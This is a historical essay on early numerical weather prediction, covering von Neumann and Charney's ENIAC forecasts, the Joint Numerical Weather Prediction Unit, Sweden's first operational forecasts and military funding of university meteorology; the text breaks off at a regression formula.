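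Braham and Malone credit the project with doing much to push manufacturers to build radar suitable for airliners. Braham was judging his own work, but the claim is plausible because the flights had shown how such radar could be used. The airlines were slow to act on the findings. Smithsonian Magazine links the eventual change to a vast air traffic jam over New York in 1954 and a collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Those events led to better air traffic control, which is different from avoiding storms, so they are weak evidence of the project's influence.

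Doswell calls the Thunderstorm Project the prototype for combining research aircraft with radar, and writes that its extra ground stations and balloon ascents became the "industry standard" for later campaigns. Morris Tepper of the Weather Bureau thought that sudden jumps in surface pressure might set off tornadoes, and in 1951 the Bureau built him a network of stations on the Plains to test the idea. The data did not support it, but the network shaped decades of storm research. *The Tornado-Research Airplane Project, 1958-1959* (Lee and David, 1961) describes the Bureau's own flights in those years. By 1996, when the National Science Foundation's *Planes, Mobile Radars Analyze Chemistry of Thunderstorms* announced a large campaign in Colorado, a civilian agency was paying for the combination of aircraft and radar that the Air Force had once supplied from its surplus.

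## The Princeton Meteorology Project and the first computer forecasts

While Horace Byers was preparing to send aircraft through thunderstorms, the mathematician John von Neumann was trying to convince the Weather Bureau that a machine could calculate the weather. He planned to build an electronic computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, New Jersey, where he worked and which had no laboratories. On 9 January 1946 he went to the Bureau's headquarters in Washington with Vladimir Zworykin, a physicist at the electronics company RCA who had invented a television camera. Reichelderfer, the Bureau's chief, had gathered about a dozen meteorologists, some of them from the military. The two men proposed using the computer to forecast the weather and eventually to control it. The participants expected to keep the meeting secret, but the New York Times carried a detailed report two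 days later, as All Our Yesterdays (2026) recounts from a history of the British Meteorological Office.

### Weather control and the Navy's contract

Zworykin had written his *Outline of Weather Proposal* the previous October. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Climate Modification Schemes*, von Neumann had called leading scientists to a meeting in Princeton at the end of 1945, where they agreed that deliberately changing the weather might be possible. They expected this to matter a great deal in the next war, since causing a drought, for example, might ruin Soviet harvests.

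Accounts differ on how much the promise of weather control mattered. The Weather Guys' *When was the use of computers for weather prediction first considered?* (2021), a column by University of Wisconsin meteorologists, traces numerical weather prediction (forecasting by solving the equations of air motion step by step on a computer) to a wish to calculate where to set off nuclear explosions. That probably overstates one motive. Lynch's *The ENIAC Forecasts* (2008) dates von Neumann's interest in turbulent fluids to the mid-1930s, when he saw that faster calculation would help the subject more than anything else. He regarded the weather as the hardest problem of this kind that anyone had conceived, which also made it the best advertisement for a new computer. Both aims led to the same first step, because nobody could steer a storm without first calculating where it would go if left alone.

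In May 1946 the Institute sent a proposal for a meteorology project to the Navy's Office of Research and Inventions, which became ONR that August. The Navy agreed to fund it, and the group's reports to the Navy begin in July. According to Lynch, the project's main goal was to investigate numerical weather prediction, and a member of the group described it the same way in ONR's journal eight years later. Neither description of the goal includes weather control. Army Ordnance contracts covered the computer. An online history of computing, *Jule Charney, Agnar Fjörtoff & John von Neumann Report the First Weather Forecast by Electronic Computer*, also lists grants from the Weather Bureau and the Air Force.

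In August 1946 the Institute held a conference to interest leading meteorologists in the project. Carl-Gustaf Rossby insisted on bringing Jule Charney, who had just finished his doctorate. Charney owed his career in meteorology to the wartime cadet programme. In 1941, as a mathematics student facing the draft, he had become a teaching assistant on UCLA's weather course, which exempted him from military service. Von Neumann's talk intrigued Charney, but he went to Chicago to work with Rossby for most of a year and then to Oslo on a National Research Fellowship.

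Harper's biographical entry *Charney, Jule Gregory* describes the project as "rudderless" until Charney took over in the spring of 1948. Philip Thompson, a young Air Force weather officer, helped keep it going and recruited for it. The group's reports to the Navy list him as a contributor, although he belonged to a different service. According to the summary of *Oral history interview with Philip Duncan Thompson* (1986), he became head of the Atmosphere Analysis Laboratory at the Air Force's Cambridge laboratories in 1948, and later worked on daily computer forecasting for the armed services and the Weather Bureau. Through Thompson, the Air Force gained more inside knowledge of the Princeton work than control over it, since Charney directed the project.

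### Why Richardson's forecast failed

The English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson had already tried to calculate the weather by hand. In *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process* (1922), he wanted to forecast from the laws of physics, much as astronomers calculate the positions of the planets, and he hoped that in "the dim future" people might compute faster than the weather changed. His one trial, a six-hour forecast for central Europe, gave a rise in surface pressure of 145 millibars, when the real pressure had barely changed.

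The pressure at the ground depends on the weight of the air above it, so it rises when more air flows into that column than out. Inflow and outflow are both large and almost cancel, so a small error in the measured winds can produce a large error in the difference between them. Winds and pressures that do not match also set off gravity waves, in which displaced air falls back and overshoots. These waves have little effect on the weather, but they make the pressure rise and fall quickly. Richardson multiplied the pressure's rate of change at one instant by six hours, as if it were constant.

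A computer that took shorter steps could follow these oscillations, but the steps would have to be very short. In each step it calculates the new value at a point on its grid from the old values at neighbouring points. If a wave crosses more than one grid interval in a step, it brings in effects from points that the calculation has ignored, and the errors grow until the numbers are useless. Three mathematicians, Courant, Friedrichs and Lewy, published the limit in 1928:

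$$\Delta t \le \frac{\Delta x}{c}$$

Here $\Delta t$ is the time step, $\Delta x$ is the distance between grid points, and $c$ is the speed of the fastest wave the equations allow. On a two-dimensional grid the exact limit is somewhat tighter.

The Princeton group's first grid had points 736 km apart at the North Pole. The fastest gravity waves travel at about 300 metres a second, so each time step in the calculation could last no more than about 41 minutes (736,000 ÷ 300 ≈ 2,450 seconds), and a one-day forecast would need 36 steps. Strong winds at the height the group studied blow at about 50 metres a second. If these winds were the fastest motion in the equations, a step could last about four hours, and a one-day forecast would need only six.

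Halving the distance between grid points quadruples their number and halves the longest possible time step, so a forecast takes eight times as much computation.

### Charney's filter

Charney removed the fast waves from the equations while keeping the motions that produce weather. He estimated the size of each term for disturbances that span thousands of kilometres and last for days, then dropped the terms too small to matter.

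In disturbances of this size, outside the tropics, the wind blows nearly along the lines of equal pressure. The force from high to low pressure almost balances the Coriolis force, the sideways deflection caused by the Earth's rotation. Meteorologists call this geostrophic balance. It lets them work out the wind from the slope of a pressure surface, an imaginary sheet on which the pressure is everywhere the same. The wind speed is

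$$V = \frac{g}{f}\,|\nabla z|$$

where $z$ is the height of the sheet, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $f$ is the Coriolis parameter, which grows from zero at the equator to its maximum at the poles. At 45 degrees north, a sheet that drops 100 metres over 500 km implies a wind of about 19 metres a second.

Gravity waves need a mismatch between wind and pressure, so equations that keep the two in balance have no gravity-wave solutions. But a perfectly balanced atmosphere would never change. Charney therefore kept the small departures from balance where they alter the rotation of the air and ignored them elsewhere. The resulting "quasi-geostrophic" equations, which he published in 1948, reduce to one equation for a quantity related to the air's spin. A forecast using this equation needs only pressure measurements at different heights to start. It also doesn't require short time steps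 or the tiny difference between inflow and outflow that had ruined Richardson's forecast.

The group began with a still simpler case, the barotropic model, which treats the atmosphere as a single layer. It solves the barotropic vorticity equation:

$$\frac{\partial \zeta}{\partial t} = -\mathbf{V}\cdot\nabla(\zeta + f)$$

Here $\zeta$ is the relative vorticity, the spin of the air relative to the ground, which is positive when anticlockwise. The Coriolis parameter $f$ is the spin that air has because the Earth is turning, and $\mathbf{V}$ is the horizontal wind. The left side is the rate at which $\zeta$ changes at a fixed place, and the right side is the rate at which the wind brings in air with a different total spin, $\zeta + f$. Each parcel of air therefore keeps the same total spin as it moves.

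Suppose air with no spin of its own moves from 45 to 55 degrees north. The Earth's contribution to its total spin rises from 0.000103 to 0.000119 per second, so the air must acquire a clockwise spin of 0.000016 per second to compensate. Its path bends to the right, back towards the south. If it goes too far south, it acquires a counterclockwise spin and bends back towards the north. This produces the large waves in the westerly winds that Rossby had analysed in 1939.

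Most meteorologists thought the equation too idealised to forecast anything. Charney and his colleagues thought that large-scale motions were mostly barotropic, and that a simple model would teach them how to handle a more complex one. Charney insisted on starting with a simple model that worked and adding one complication at a time.

### Thirty-three days at Aberdeen

By 1950 the model was ready, but the Institute's computer was not. Reichelderfer arranged for the group to use ENIAC, a 30-ton machine with 18,000 valves at the Army's Ballistics Research Laboratories in Aberdeen, Maryland. The meteorologists Charney, Ragnar Fjørtoft, John Freeman, George Platzman and Joseph Smagorinsky arrived on 5 March and worked for 33 days and nights with only brief interruptions.

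The group took its starting data from the Weather Bureau's hand-drawn maps of the 500-millibar surface, which lies at about 5,500 metres, roughly halfway up the atmosphere by weight. They read off the surface's height at 304 points on a 19-by-16 grid covering North America and parts of the neighbouring oceans. At each step, ENIAC calculated the air's spin from the heights, worked out how the wind would move that spin, and solved another equation to convert the change in spin into a change in height. It then updated the heights for the next step and started again. Because the calculation had no information from outside the grid, the group kept the heights along the grid's edge fixed for the whole day.

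The group tried time steps of one, two and three hours, and all were stable. If the equations had still included the fast waves, even the one-hour step would have exceeded the stability limit.

Solving for the heights took the most work. Von Neumann devised a direct method because it suited ENIAC better than repeated approximation. It used four sets of Fourier transforms (sums of sine waves) in each time step. The machine could hold only about ten numbers in its working memory, so it punched intermediate results onto cards, which the operators sorted, sometimes merged with other cards, and fed back in. Each time step required 14 such card operations, and the month's work used about 100,000 cards. ENIAC typically broke down every few hours. A 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours, including the card handling.

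Women did much of this labour and got little credit for it. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Norma Gilbarg, Ellen-Kristine Eliassen and Margaret Smagorinsky spent hundreds of hours doing by hand the calculations that ENIAC would later need to do. Klara von Neumann, John's wife and an experienced ENIAC programmer, may have made the largest single contribution, according to the magazine. Most or all of the machine's operators were also women, and they were thanked only in the published paper's acknowledgements.

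### How good were the forecasts?

Charney, Fjørtoft and von Neumann published four forecasts, all for days in January and February 1949, and judged them by eye. They called the 5 January forecast "uniformly poor" because it moved a deep low over the United States too slowly and distorted its shape. Charney thought the 31 January forecast was surprisingly good.

Lynch recreated the four forecasts on a laptop in 2007, following the original method but starting from a modern reconstruction of the weather in 1949. He used two measures to compare them with persistence, the assumption that tomorrow will be the same as today. The root-mean-square error gives the typical size of the error in the height of the pressure surface, and the S1 score measures errors in the surface's slope. Lower is better for both.

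| Start of forecast | Height error, computer (m) | Height error, persistence (m) | S1, computer | S1, persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January 1949 | 113 | 95 | 61 | 62 |
| 30 January 1949 | 99 | 115 | 46 | 63 |
| 31 January 1949 | 93 | 89 | 46 | 58 |
| 13 February 1949 | 82 | 81 | 39 | 50 |

Persistence, which assumes no change in the weather, had a smaller height error than the computer forecast in three of the four cases, though by only a metre on 13 February. The computer forecast had the better S1 score, which measures error in the slope of the height field, in all four cases, and by a wide margin in three. The slope matters more to a pilot than the height because it determines the wind.

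Part of the height error in the computer forecasts was an offset across the whole map, which does not alter the calculated wind. The average error was between 31 and 56 metres for the computer forecasts and at most 20 for persistence. Subtracting the square of the average error from the square of the total error and taking the square root leaves errors of 98 metres for the computer and 95 for persistence on 5 January, 94 and 115 on 30 January, 86 and 87 on 31 January, and 72 and 81 on 13 February. By this measure, the computer forecasts were more accurate on two days, about equal on one and slightly less accurate on one.

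Lynch also found that a small change would have improved the forecasts. When the group converted heights into spin, it left out a term that comes from the change in the Coriolis parameter with latitude. When he reran the forecasts with a version of the equation that avoids this omission, the height errors fell to 107, 89, 88 and 72 metres, so the computer beat persistence in three of the four cases. The original group had measurements of height but not of the quantity this version uses, and had no time on ENIAC to try alternatives.

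Four forecasts are a very small sample. Upper-air measurements over the oceans were also scarce in 1949, so some of the apparent error may come from mistakes in the maps. For instance, the Bureau's map for 6 January shows a low over the Gulf of California that is missing from the modern reconstruction.

Charney sent Richardson the paper, and Richardson asked his wife Dorothy to decide, map by map, whether the computer or persistence had come closer to the observed weather. She gave the computer a slight advantage overall and thought it clearly better for 31 January, the forecast that had impressed Charney. Richardson called the new work "an enormous scientific advance" on his own.

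### What the Navy received

The group's progress reports to ONR, *Electronic Computer Project Meteorology Group* by Charney, Eliassen and colleagues, run from July 1946 to September 1952. According to Shuman's *Weather prediction* (1979), the Institute announced its own computer on 10 June 1952. It could make the ENIAC forecast in five minutes. In the summer of 1951, scientists from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory had already run a thermonuclear calculation on it around the clock for about 60 days.

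The Institute for Advanced Study's *Final Report on Contract No. DA-36-034-ORD-1023* (1954) covers the year from July 1952. In its preface, von Neumann explains that he reported on one Army Ordnance contract and two ONR contracts together because their objectives overlapped so much. The Army contract had paid for running the calculations, and ONR for the mathematics and programming behind them. The calculations included a spherical blast wave, which was of obvious use to the Army, as well as amplifiers and a particle accelerator. They also included Nils Barricelli's experiments in artificial evolution, which had no obvious use to the Army. In these experiments, numbers reproduced and mutated in a "universe" of 512 cells, and Barricelli looked for parallels with living organisms.

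The meteorologists filled about 40 pages. They wrote that their main problem for the year was predicting changes in the flow of the air between 12 hours and about two days ahead, and warned that this would not by itself predict rain or cloud. They devoted ten pages to methods of repeated approximation for solving the equation that converts spin into height. On a square grid with $l$ intervals along each side, a method by Stanley Frankel converges about $2l/\pi$ times as fast as the older Liebmann method. On the group's later grid, with 18 intervals to a side, that is about 11 times as fast. The method would have helped anyone, military or civilian, who had the same type of equation to solve.

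In April 1954 the Office of Naval Research's journal published an account of the project by Bruce Gilchrist, a member of the group. The group now had models that used the pressure at one, two or three heights. For the three-level model, staff read values off maps at 361 points, 300 km apart, for heights of about 3,000, 10,000 and 24,000 feet. The computer then produced a one-day forecast in 48 minutes, using about a million multiplications. The group tested its models on a violent storm of November 1950, which forecasters had missed and which had damaged Princeton. For the day on which the storm developed, each added level improved the forecast. In a more recent case, the three-level model correctly predicted that a low would move up the East Coast, where it brought heavy snow. A human forecaster had expected it to go out to sea.

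Gilchrist reported success in all three cases of storm formation the group had tried, but added that the group would need a much longer series of cases to be sure. The group had picked storms already known to be difficult, and had not yet shown how often the model would predict storms that did not form.

The article contains nothing specifically naval. Its forecast area covered most of the United States and Canada, and ships appear only as places to take observations. This area suited the meteorologists because most of the observations came from land. If the Navy had wanted to dictate the work, it would presumably have asked for forecasts over the ocean sooner.

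### ONR's terms and von Neumann's standing

The Navy's contract placed few visible limits on the scientists. Charney published his filtered equations in a Norwegian journal and the ENIAC forecasts in a Swedish one. The project also sent its engineering reports to anyone interested, and the Institute for Advanced Study's *Electronic Computer Project* lists machines in Stockholm, Munich and Moscow as copies of the project's computer. Much of this freedom was ordinary ONR practice. The Chicago physicists who flew in ONR's bombers had similar freedom, and ONR's chief scientist, Emanuel Piore, wrote in the same issue as Gilchrist's article that both the Navy's needs and changes in the scientific community determined what ONR supported.

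The project's sponsors were probably patient because of von Neumann's reputation. Almost four years passed between the first contract and the first forecast, and for nearly two of them the group had no clear direction. Martin's *Numerical Weather Prediction from The Mind of von Neumann to Reality* points out that, of the three men who signed the 1950 paper, only he already had a strong reputation. He had been advising the Army laboratory that owned ENIAC since 1940 and the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance since 1941, and he was a consultant to Los Alamos. He also got the computer into the Institute despite objections from some of its professors. A lesser-known meteorologist might have received equally generous terms from ONR, but would have had trouble getting the Army to pay for a computer.

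Charney had begun using filtering approximations in his doctoral thesis, before he met von Neumann, and worked out the general version in Oslo on his civilian fellowship, so neither the Navy nor von Neumann's connections produced the filter. But Harper writes that von Neumann's proposal drove part of that work, so the computer did influence the question Charney asked. Norman Phillips, who joined the group at Princeton, wrote in an obituary of Charney (reprinted in the IEEE Computer Society's *Jule G. Charney*) that scientists in England, Norway and the Soviet Union were independently developing the same equations. He thought computer forecasting would have come eventually without Charney, but doubted that a first attempt anywhere else would have succeeded so well.

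## The Joint Numerical Weather Prediction Unit

By 1954 the Princeton group had tested its models only on past days it had selected, chiefly the storm of November 1950. A weather service has to forecast every day, before the weather arrives. The Weather Bureau, the Air Force and the Navy took on that task together in the Joint Numerical Weather Prediction Unit. By most accounts, the unit needed about four years to produce useful forecasts.

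### Three services and one committee

The heads of the three weather services already sat on the Joint Meteorological Committee, which came under the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Yang (2025), in *The First Compute Arms Race*, writes that the ENIAC forecasts impressed the committee, which in late 1952 commissioned a subcommittee to study the method's potential. By the summer of 1953 the subcommittee had warned that the work would be slow and difficult but recommended a joint unit, and all three services agreed.

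Yang dates the unit's creation to 1 July 1953. Philip Thompson, the Air Force officer who had helped keep the Princeton project going, worked in the unit and gave the date as 1 July 1954 at a conference in Frankfurt in May 1956 (*Symposium über Numerische Wettervorhersage in Frankfurt a. M*, Deutscher Wetterdienst, 1957). Most likely, the committee decided to create the unit in the summer of 1953 and the unit started work a year later at Suitland, Maryland, near Washington.

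The three services shared the staff, the cost and the management. The first director, George Cressman, was an Air Force meteorologist who became chief of the Weather Bureau in 1965. Moyers (2004), in *Weather Prediction for the Jet Age*, argues that the Air Force's weather service did at least as much as anyone to get the unit established, because it wanted better forecasts for jet fighters and bombers. Moyers worked for that service's successor and relied heavily on Air Force documents, so he may understate what the others did. The Weather Bureau's chief, for example, had arranged the ENIAC runs.

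The agreement to share a unit left open how to run it. Harper's *From ad hoc committee to (almost) operational NWP* (2004) lists the problems unrelated to modelling: finding a computer, a building, money and people; combining three institutional cultures; and dealing with federal officials who did not always understand what the unit needed. In Polarfront (2004), the magazine of the Swedish Meteorological Society, Anders Persson draws on Harper's doctoral thesis and blames rivalry between civilian and military meteorologists, and between the Navy and the Air Force, for delaying the joint project by a couple of years.

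### The forecasts of 1955 and 1956

The unit tested its programs on a computer at IBM's headquarters in late 1954 and installed its own, an IBM 701, in March 1955. The 701's fast memory held 4,096 short numbers, compared with about ten for ENIAC's. The unit began daily forecasts on 6 May 1955, using the three-level model from Princeton.

NOAA, the Weather Bureau's present parent agency, calls the early results "very disappointing" in *Our History* and says forecasters could not use them. Morone and Gillis, in *The History of Numerical Weather Prediction*, agree that the early forecasts could not compete with manual ones. Persson writes that the model had done well on the storm of November 1950, but seemed able to handle only autumn storms once it ran every day.

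Thompson gave a much more cheerful account in Frankfurt. By then the unit was running three models:

| Model | Grid points | Spacing | Forecast length | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-level | 551 | 275 km | 24 and 36 hours | Daily |
| One-level (barotropic) | 460 | 550 km | 24, 48 and 72 hours | Daily |
| Thermotropic | 1,020 | 300 km | 36 hours | Four times a week |

Thompson devised the thermotropic model. It allowed for differences in temperature but assumed that the lines of equal temperature ran in the same direction at every height, so two pressure surfaces were enough to describe the whole depth of the atmosphere.

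He compared the forecasts with maps drawn by hand at the National Weather Analysis Center, which was responsible for short-range forecasts over the United States. The comparison used S1, the slope score on which the ENIAC forecasts beat persistence. Thompson described it as essentially the size of the error in the geostrophic wind divided by the size of that wind:

$$S_1 \approx 100 \times \frac{\text{root-mean-square error of the forecast wind}}{\text{root-mean-square wind}}$$

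If the wind is typically 20 metres a second and the forecast is typically wrong by 8, the score is about 40.

Over five months, the one-level and three-level models did about as well as the human forecasters at 500 millibars, the level of the ENIAC forecasts. The one-level model did slightly better than the three-level one, but the difference was not significant. At 1,000 millibars, close to sea level, the three-level forecasts appeared slightly worse than the hand-drawn maps.

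Differences in the height being forecast probably explain part of the disagreement with the later histories. A forecaster who has to predict rain, cloud and surface wind gains little from a good map of the air at 500 millibars, about 5,500 metres up, if the map near the ground is worse than his own. Thompson also had a model to promote. He said that the thermotropic model had been clearly and consistently better than the human forecasters at 500 millibars since 3 April, but that was less than two months of forecasts. Persson judges that the thermotropic model was bad in its own way.

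### Why the one-level model won

Thompson's staff reviewed more than 500 forecasts to find out what had gone wrong. The three-level model had repeatedly predicted false areas of high pressure near the ground. The most likely cause was a shortcut in the equations that in places replaced the air's actual spin and stability with constant standard values. Thompson tested this explanation by running his own model with and without the shortcut, and found it at least partly right.

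Other errors came from the edge of the grid, which was only slightly larger than the United States in the three-level model. Within 36 hours, these errors could spoil the forecast over an area half the size of the country. The solution was a much larger grid, which was practical with a one-level model. The machine took about an hour to produce and print a 72-hour one-level forecast and an hour and a half for a 36-hour three-level forecast, even though the one-level grid covered more than three times the area.

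All the models moved weather systems too slowly and let small, meaningless ripples grow, because they estimated slopes from widely spaced points. The unit found that more exact formulas and occasional smoothing corrected both faults. Assuming an exact balance between wind and pressure also produced false highs in the subtropics, and the unit reduced the error by starting from winds that satisfied a more accurate balance.

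The Air Force's Cambridge laboratories had compared models separately, in a test that W. Lawrence Gates described at the same conference. His group used the barotropic and thermotropic models to make 60 one-day forecasts on a grid of 414 points over the United States and its surroundings. The forecasts covered only one winter month, January 1953. The group then correlated the predicted changes in height with the real ones, where 1 means a perfect match in pattern and 0 means none. At 500 millibars the median correlation was 0.80 for both models. The thermotropic model's extra physics brought no gain at that level, but it made a forecast possible at 1,000 millibars, where the model scored 0.69. Gates thought the forecasts compared well with conventional ones, though they also moved mature storms slightly too slowly, and the Rocky Mountains had a marked effect on the errors.

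The Americans fell back on the one-level model in 1957, according to Persson, because nothing else gave usable results. NOAA dates the useful version to 1958, when it had better numerical methods, automatic preparation of the starting data, an eight-sided grid covering the northern hemisphere and a faster computer, the IBM 704. The larger grid caused a new problem by letting the longest waves in the westerly winds drift westward in the forecasts, which the fixed edges of the smaller grid had prevented.

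The improved model could no longer predict the formation of storms, the ability that had made the November 1950 result so exciting. A barotropic model has no temperature contrasts and cannot turn heat into wind, so it can move an existing storm but not create one.

According to Yang's history, the S1 scores of the daily computer forecasts had begun to improve on their starting level by 1958, and by 1960 the computer was beginning to outperform human forecasters. Thompson's claim that computer and human forecasts were already equally good in 1956 was therefore premature in general, though it may well have been true of the 500-millibar maps he measured.

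The choice of model can be assessed by comparison with Britain's Meteorological Office, whose head of research preferred a model with temperature contrasts. The Office had to borrow computer time until 1959, and Yang concludes that it combined the more demanding model with the weaker machines. It did not begin daily computer forecasts until November 1965. However, British meteorologists had some reason to distrust the simple model, which suited American conditions better than British ones.

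### Data, staff and the choice of product

Weather reports reached Suitland by teletype from unevenly scattered stations, but the models required a value at every grid point. For the three-level model, a program did most of the conversion, though staff still filled in the oceans by hand. For the other two models, they interpolated all the starting values manually. The unit's meteorologists wrote all their own programs for formatting and analysing the data, although they were not computer specialists, according to *Early Times & Numerical Weather Prediction*, a magazine history of the subject. One of the methods, the Cressman analysis, became a standard.

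The three-level forecast covered the 36 hours after observations made at 15:00 Greenwich time. It was usually ready by 23:30, more than eight hours into that period.

The unit produced complete forecasts every day, rather than tools to help forecasters draw their maps. Yang describes this as the unit's own decision, but NOAA's history says that the unit began by issuing hand-made products until the Joint Meteorological Committee directed it towards computer forecasts. The early forecasts disappointed the people who received them, but in both accounts daily production helped in the end. Yang thinks it concentrated effort on problems such as data handling, and Morone and Gillis write that it exposed faults in the models quickly. Thompson's catalogue of errors supports them, since it drew on a run of 500 forecasts that a group testing a few chosen cases would not have had.

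### Why the partners separated

In January 1958 the joint unit merged with the National Weather Analysis Center to form the civilian National Meteorological Center. The Air Force set up its own center in Omaha, Nebraska, and the Navy set up one in Monterey, California.

Thormeyer, Clancy and Clarke (2004), in *The evolution of Fleet Numerical Meteorology and Oceanography Center*, attribute the split mainly to the different needs of the agencies' customers. All three came from the Navy side, but the centres' later work supports their explanation. The Monterey centre became an early leader in forecasting ocean waves, which mattered little to people inland. By 2004 it was running its computers in a classified environment and sending its forecasts to ships and Marine units over secure links. The Omaha centre made global forecasts to support military operations, while the Weather Bureau needed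 to forecast rain and temperature for the American public.

These differences had not mattered much in 1954. Nobody had a reliable computer forecast, and a map of the flow at 500 millibars was of some use to all three services. Sharing also saved each service from buying a costly machine to test an unproven method. Once the method worked, the services wanted forecasts for different areas, heights and hours. Rivalry may also have played a part, given how hard it had been to bring them together, though the Navy centre's account does not mention it.

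The civilian centre kept its research closely tied to daily forecasting. Frederick Shuman, then its director, judged in *The research and development program at the National Meteorological Center* (1972) that the improvements in its forecasts had come almost exclusively from its own staff, though outside scientists had supplied ideas.

### Sweden got there first

Carl-Gustaf Rossby had returned to Sweden in 1947 and gathered an international group in Stockholm. In 1948 the United States refused to sell Sweden computers, so the Swedes built their own. Their second machine, BESK, was working by the end of 1953 and was probably the most powerful in the world for a short time.

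Rossby wanted to run daily forecasts on it and first asked the civilian weather service, which could not find the money at short notice and did not want to risk it on something so experimental. He then turned to Oscar Herrlin, head of the Swedish Air Force's weather service, who had broken away from the civilian one in 1944 and thought that conventional forecasting had stopped improving. The Air Force paid the cost, which was small relative to a military budget.

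The group made its first forecast in real time in March 1954. That autumn, from 26 September to 3 October, Sweden held its largest mobilisation exercise since the war, with 45,000 troops. The army set off several tons of conventional explosive to imitate an atomic bomb. Forecasts of the upper winds would show where the fallout from a real bomb might drift. The group used BESK to produce forecasts up to 72 hours ahead, and towards the end of the week it predicted, a couple of days in advance, that high pressure would settle over Scandinavia.

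Regular Swedish forecasts began on 1 December 1954, five months before the American ones. *The Meteorological Auto Code (MAC) and Numerical Weather Prediction (NWP) at SMHI* (Bengtsson, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2015), a report from the civilian service that had hesitated, also calls the 1954 forecast the world's first operational one.

Herrlin reported to the Frankfurt conference on the forecasts' first six months. Besides calculating correlations, he had five judges from four weather services in three countries mark the maps from 1 to 5. There were no conventional 72-hour forecasts, so the judges compared the computer's 72-hour forecasts with conventional 48-hour forecasts issued a day later, which used an extra day's observations. The computer's maps were at least as good overall. In the first winter the work took three or four meteorologists and as many assistants a day. After the group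 automated the analysis of the starting data, it took one meteorologist and two or three assistants.

Persson credits the Swedish lead to a powerful computer, leading scientists and foreign money. The Swedes also had a single funder, and they started with the barotropic model, which the Americans returned to after trying a more complex one. Charney had regarded the barotropic model as a compromise forced on him by slow computers, whereas Rossby thought it could predict more than the drift of existing weather systems.

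The Swedish Air Force supplied computer time and was willing to risk money on a method that might fail, but it did not choose the model or the scientific question. Rossby had both before he found his sponsor, and the Stockholm group was forecasting in real time six months before the exercise. The United States Air Force's Geophysics Research Directorate also helped pay for the group's research on the barotropic model.

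## Air Force and Navy contracts with university meteorologists

The Air Force's Geophysics Research Directorate (GRD), which helped to pay for Rossby's work in Stockholm, was a much bigger presence in the United States. Liebowitz puts its research contracts at about $5 million in the 1951 fiscal year, some 55 times the $90,000 that the Weather Bureau had for outside research in 1950. The gap in meteorology proper was smaller, because much of GRD's money went to research on the upper atmosphere. At the end of 1949 its contracts for the air above 100,000 feet totaled nearly $3.5 million. If the split was similar a year later, about $1.5 million was left for everything else, including the Sun, the ionosphere and earthquakes, and the Air Force outspent the Bureau on outside weather research by at most 17 to one.

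Even so, this was a lot of money for a small field. According to the National Academies' *The Changing Context for Atmospheric Science*, American universities still awarded only 10 to 15 doctorates a year in the subject in the late 1950s. By 1948 GRD had contracts with all five of the wartime cadet schools (MIT, Chicago, Caltech, New York University and UCLA). It also had contracts with Alaska, Columbia, Florida, Johns Hopkins, New Mexico, Penn State, Stanford and the Institute for Advanced Study, where it and ONR shared the cost of the computer forecasting project.

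GRD also paid for reference works for the whole profession. It hired the American Meteorological Society to produce *Meteorological Abstracts*, a running guide to new papers, from 1950, and the *Compendium of Meteorology*, a large survey of the subject, in 1951. A committee of leading meteorologists, including Horace Byers of the Thunderstorm Project, oversaw the *Compendium*. GRD shared the cost of the *Glossary of Meteorology*, published in 1959, with ONR, the Army Signal Corps, the Air Force's weather service and the Weather Bureau. The *Glossary* was as useful to Weather Bureau forecasters as to military ones.

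### What keeps the winds blowing

Victor Starr studied jet streams under Rossby at Chicago before moving to MIT in 1947, where he ran the General Circulation Project with Air Force funding. Edward Lorenz joined the project in 1948, right after his doctorate. Robert White, whom President Kennedy later made chief of the Weather Bureau, supervised the graduate students.

Starr's group wanted to know how the atmosphere moves angular momentum, a measure of the air's rotation around the Earth's axis. In the tropics, surface winds blow mostly from the east, against the Earth's rotation, so friction with the ground adds angular momentum to the air. In the middle latitudes, they blow mostly from the west, and friction removes it. Unless the atmosphere carried angular momentum from the tropics to the middle latitudes, friction would stop both sets of winds.

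Travelling highs and lows can do this without any net movement of air. Suppose that along half of a circle of latitude the air moves north at 10 metres a second while also blowing from the west at 30. Along the other half it moves south at 10 and blows from the west at 20. As much air goes south as north, but the northbound air carries more westerly motion:

$$\overline{uv} = \tfrac{1}{2}(30 \times 10) + \tfrac{1}{2}(20 \times -10) = 50 \ \text{m}^2/\text{s}^2$$

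Here $u$ is the wind from the west, $v$ is the wind towards the north, and the bar is an average around the circle. Starr, White and Lorenz estimated this quantity from balloon soundings. They first published results in a 1950 joint report by MIT and the Air Force, listed in The Online Books Page's *More about Edward N Lorenz*.

Starr and others found that the large eddies feed energy into the main westerly current, whereas turbulence slows water in a pipe. Emanuel (2011), in *Edward Norton Lorenz*, a memoir by a fellow MIT meteorologist, explains how Lorenz then worked out where the energy comes from. If cold air and warm air stand side by side and somebody removes a wall between them, the cold air slides under the warm air, the centre of mass drops, and the lost potential energy becomes motion. Lorenz defined "available potential energy" as the most energy that the atmosphere could release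 by such a rearrangement, without any heating or cooling. It is a small part of the air's total heat and gravitational energy, most of which could never turn into wind.

Lorenz could then follow the energy through the system. Uneven heating between the equator and the poles builds up a store of available energy, which the eddies draw on and turn into wind. Most of this wind breaks up into smaller and smaller eddies until friction destroys it, while some goes back into the average westerlies. He published this in 1955 in *Tellus*, the Swedish journal that had carried the ENIAC forecasts.

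The Air Force had an obvious interest in this project because it needed to know about high-altitude winds over long distances. Starr was interested in the jet stream before his contract. Military money made it possible to work through great numbers of soundings by hand, which shaped how the young theorists spent their days. *The Saltzman–Lorenz Exchange in 1961* (Lewis and Lakshmivarahan, 2024) describes Lorenz and Barry Saltzman, another of Starr's protégés, as theoretically inclined men whom the project set to work on observations. That assignment looks more like Starr's decision than the Air Force's. GRD also did not limit Lorenz to studying the Earth. After he visited astronomers and meteorologists at the Lowell Observatory in Arizona, it published his article on the depth of Jupiter's atmosphere in its own series of research papers.

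At UCLA, Jakob Bjerknes and Yale Mintz ran a parallel circulation project, also under an Air Force contract.

### Lorenz tests a statistical method

In 1955 Thomas Malone, who had edited the *Compendium*, left MIT to run a private weather research centre in Hartford, Connecticut. Lorenz took over Malone's post and statistical forecasting project, although he knew little about statistics.

Statistical forecasters looked for relationships in past weather. In linear regression, the forecast is a weighted sum of today's measurements:

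$$\hat{y} = b_0 + b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2 + \dots + b_n x_n$$

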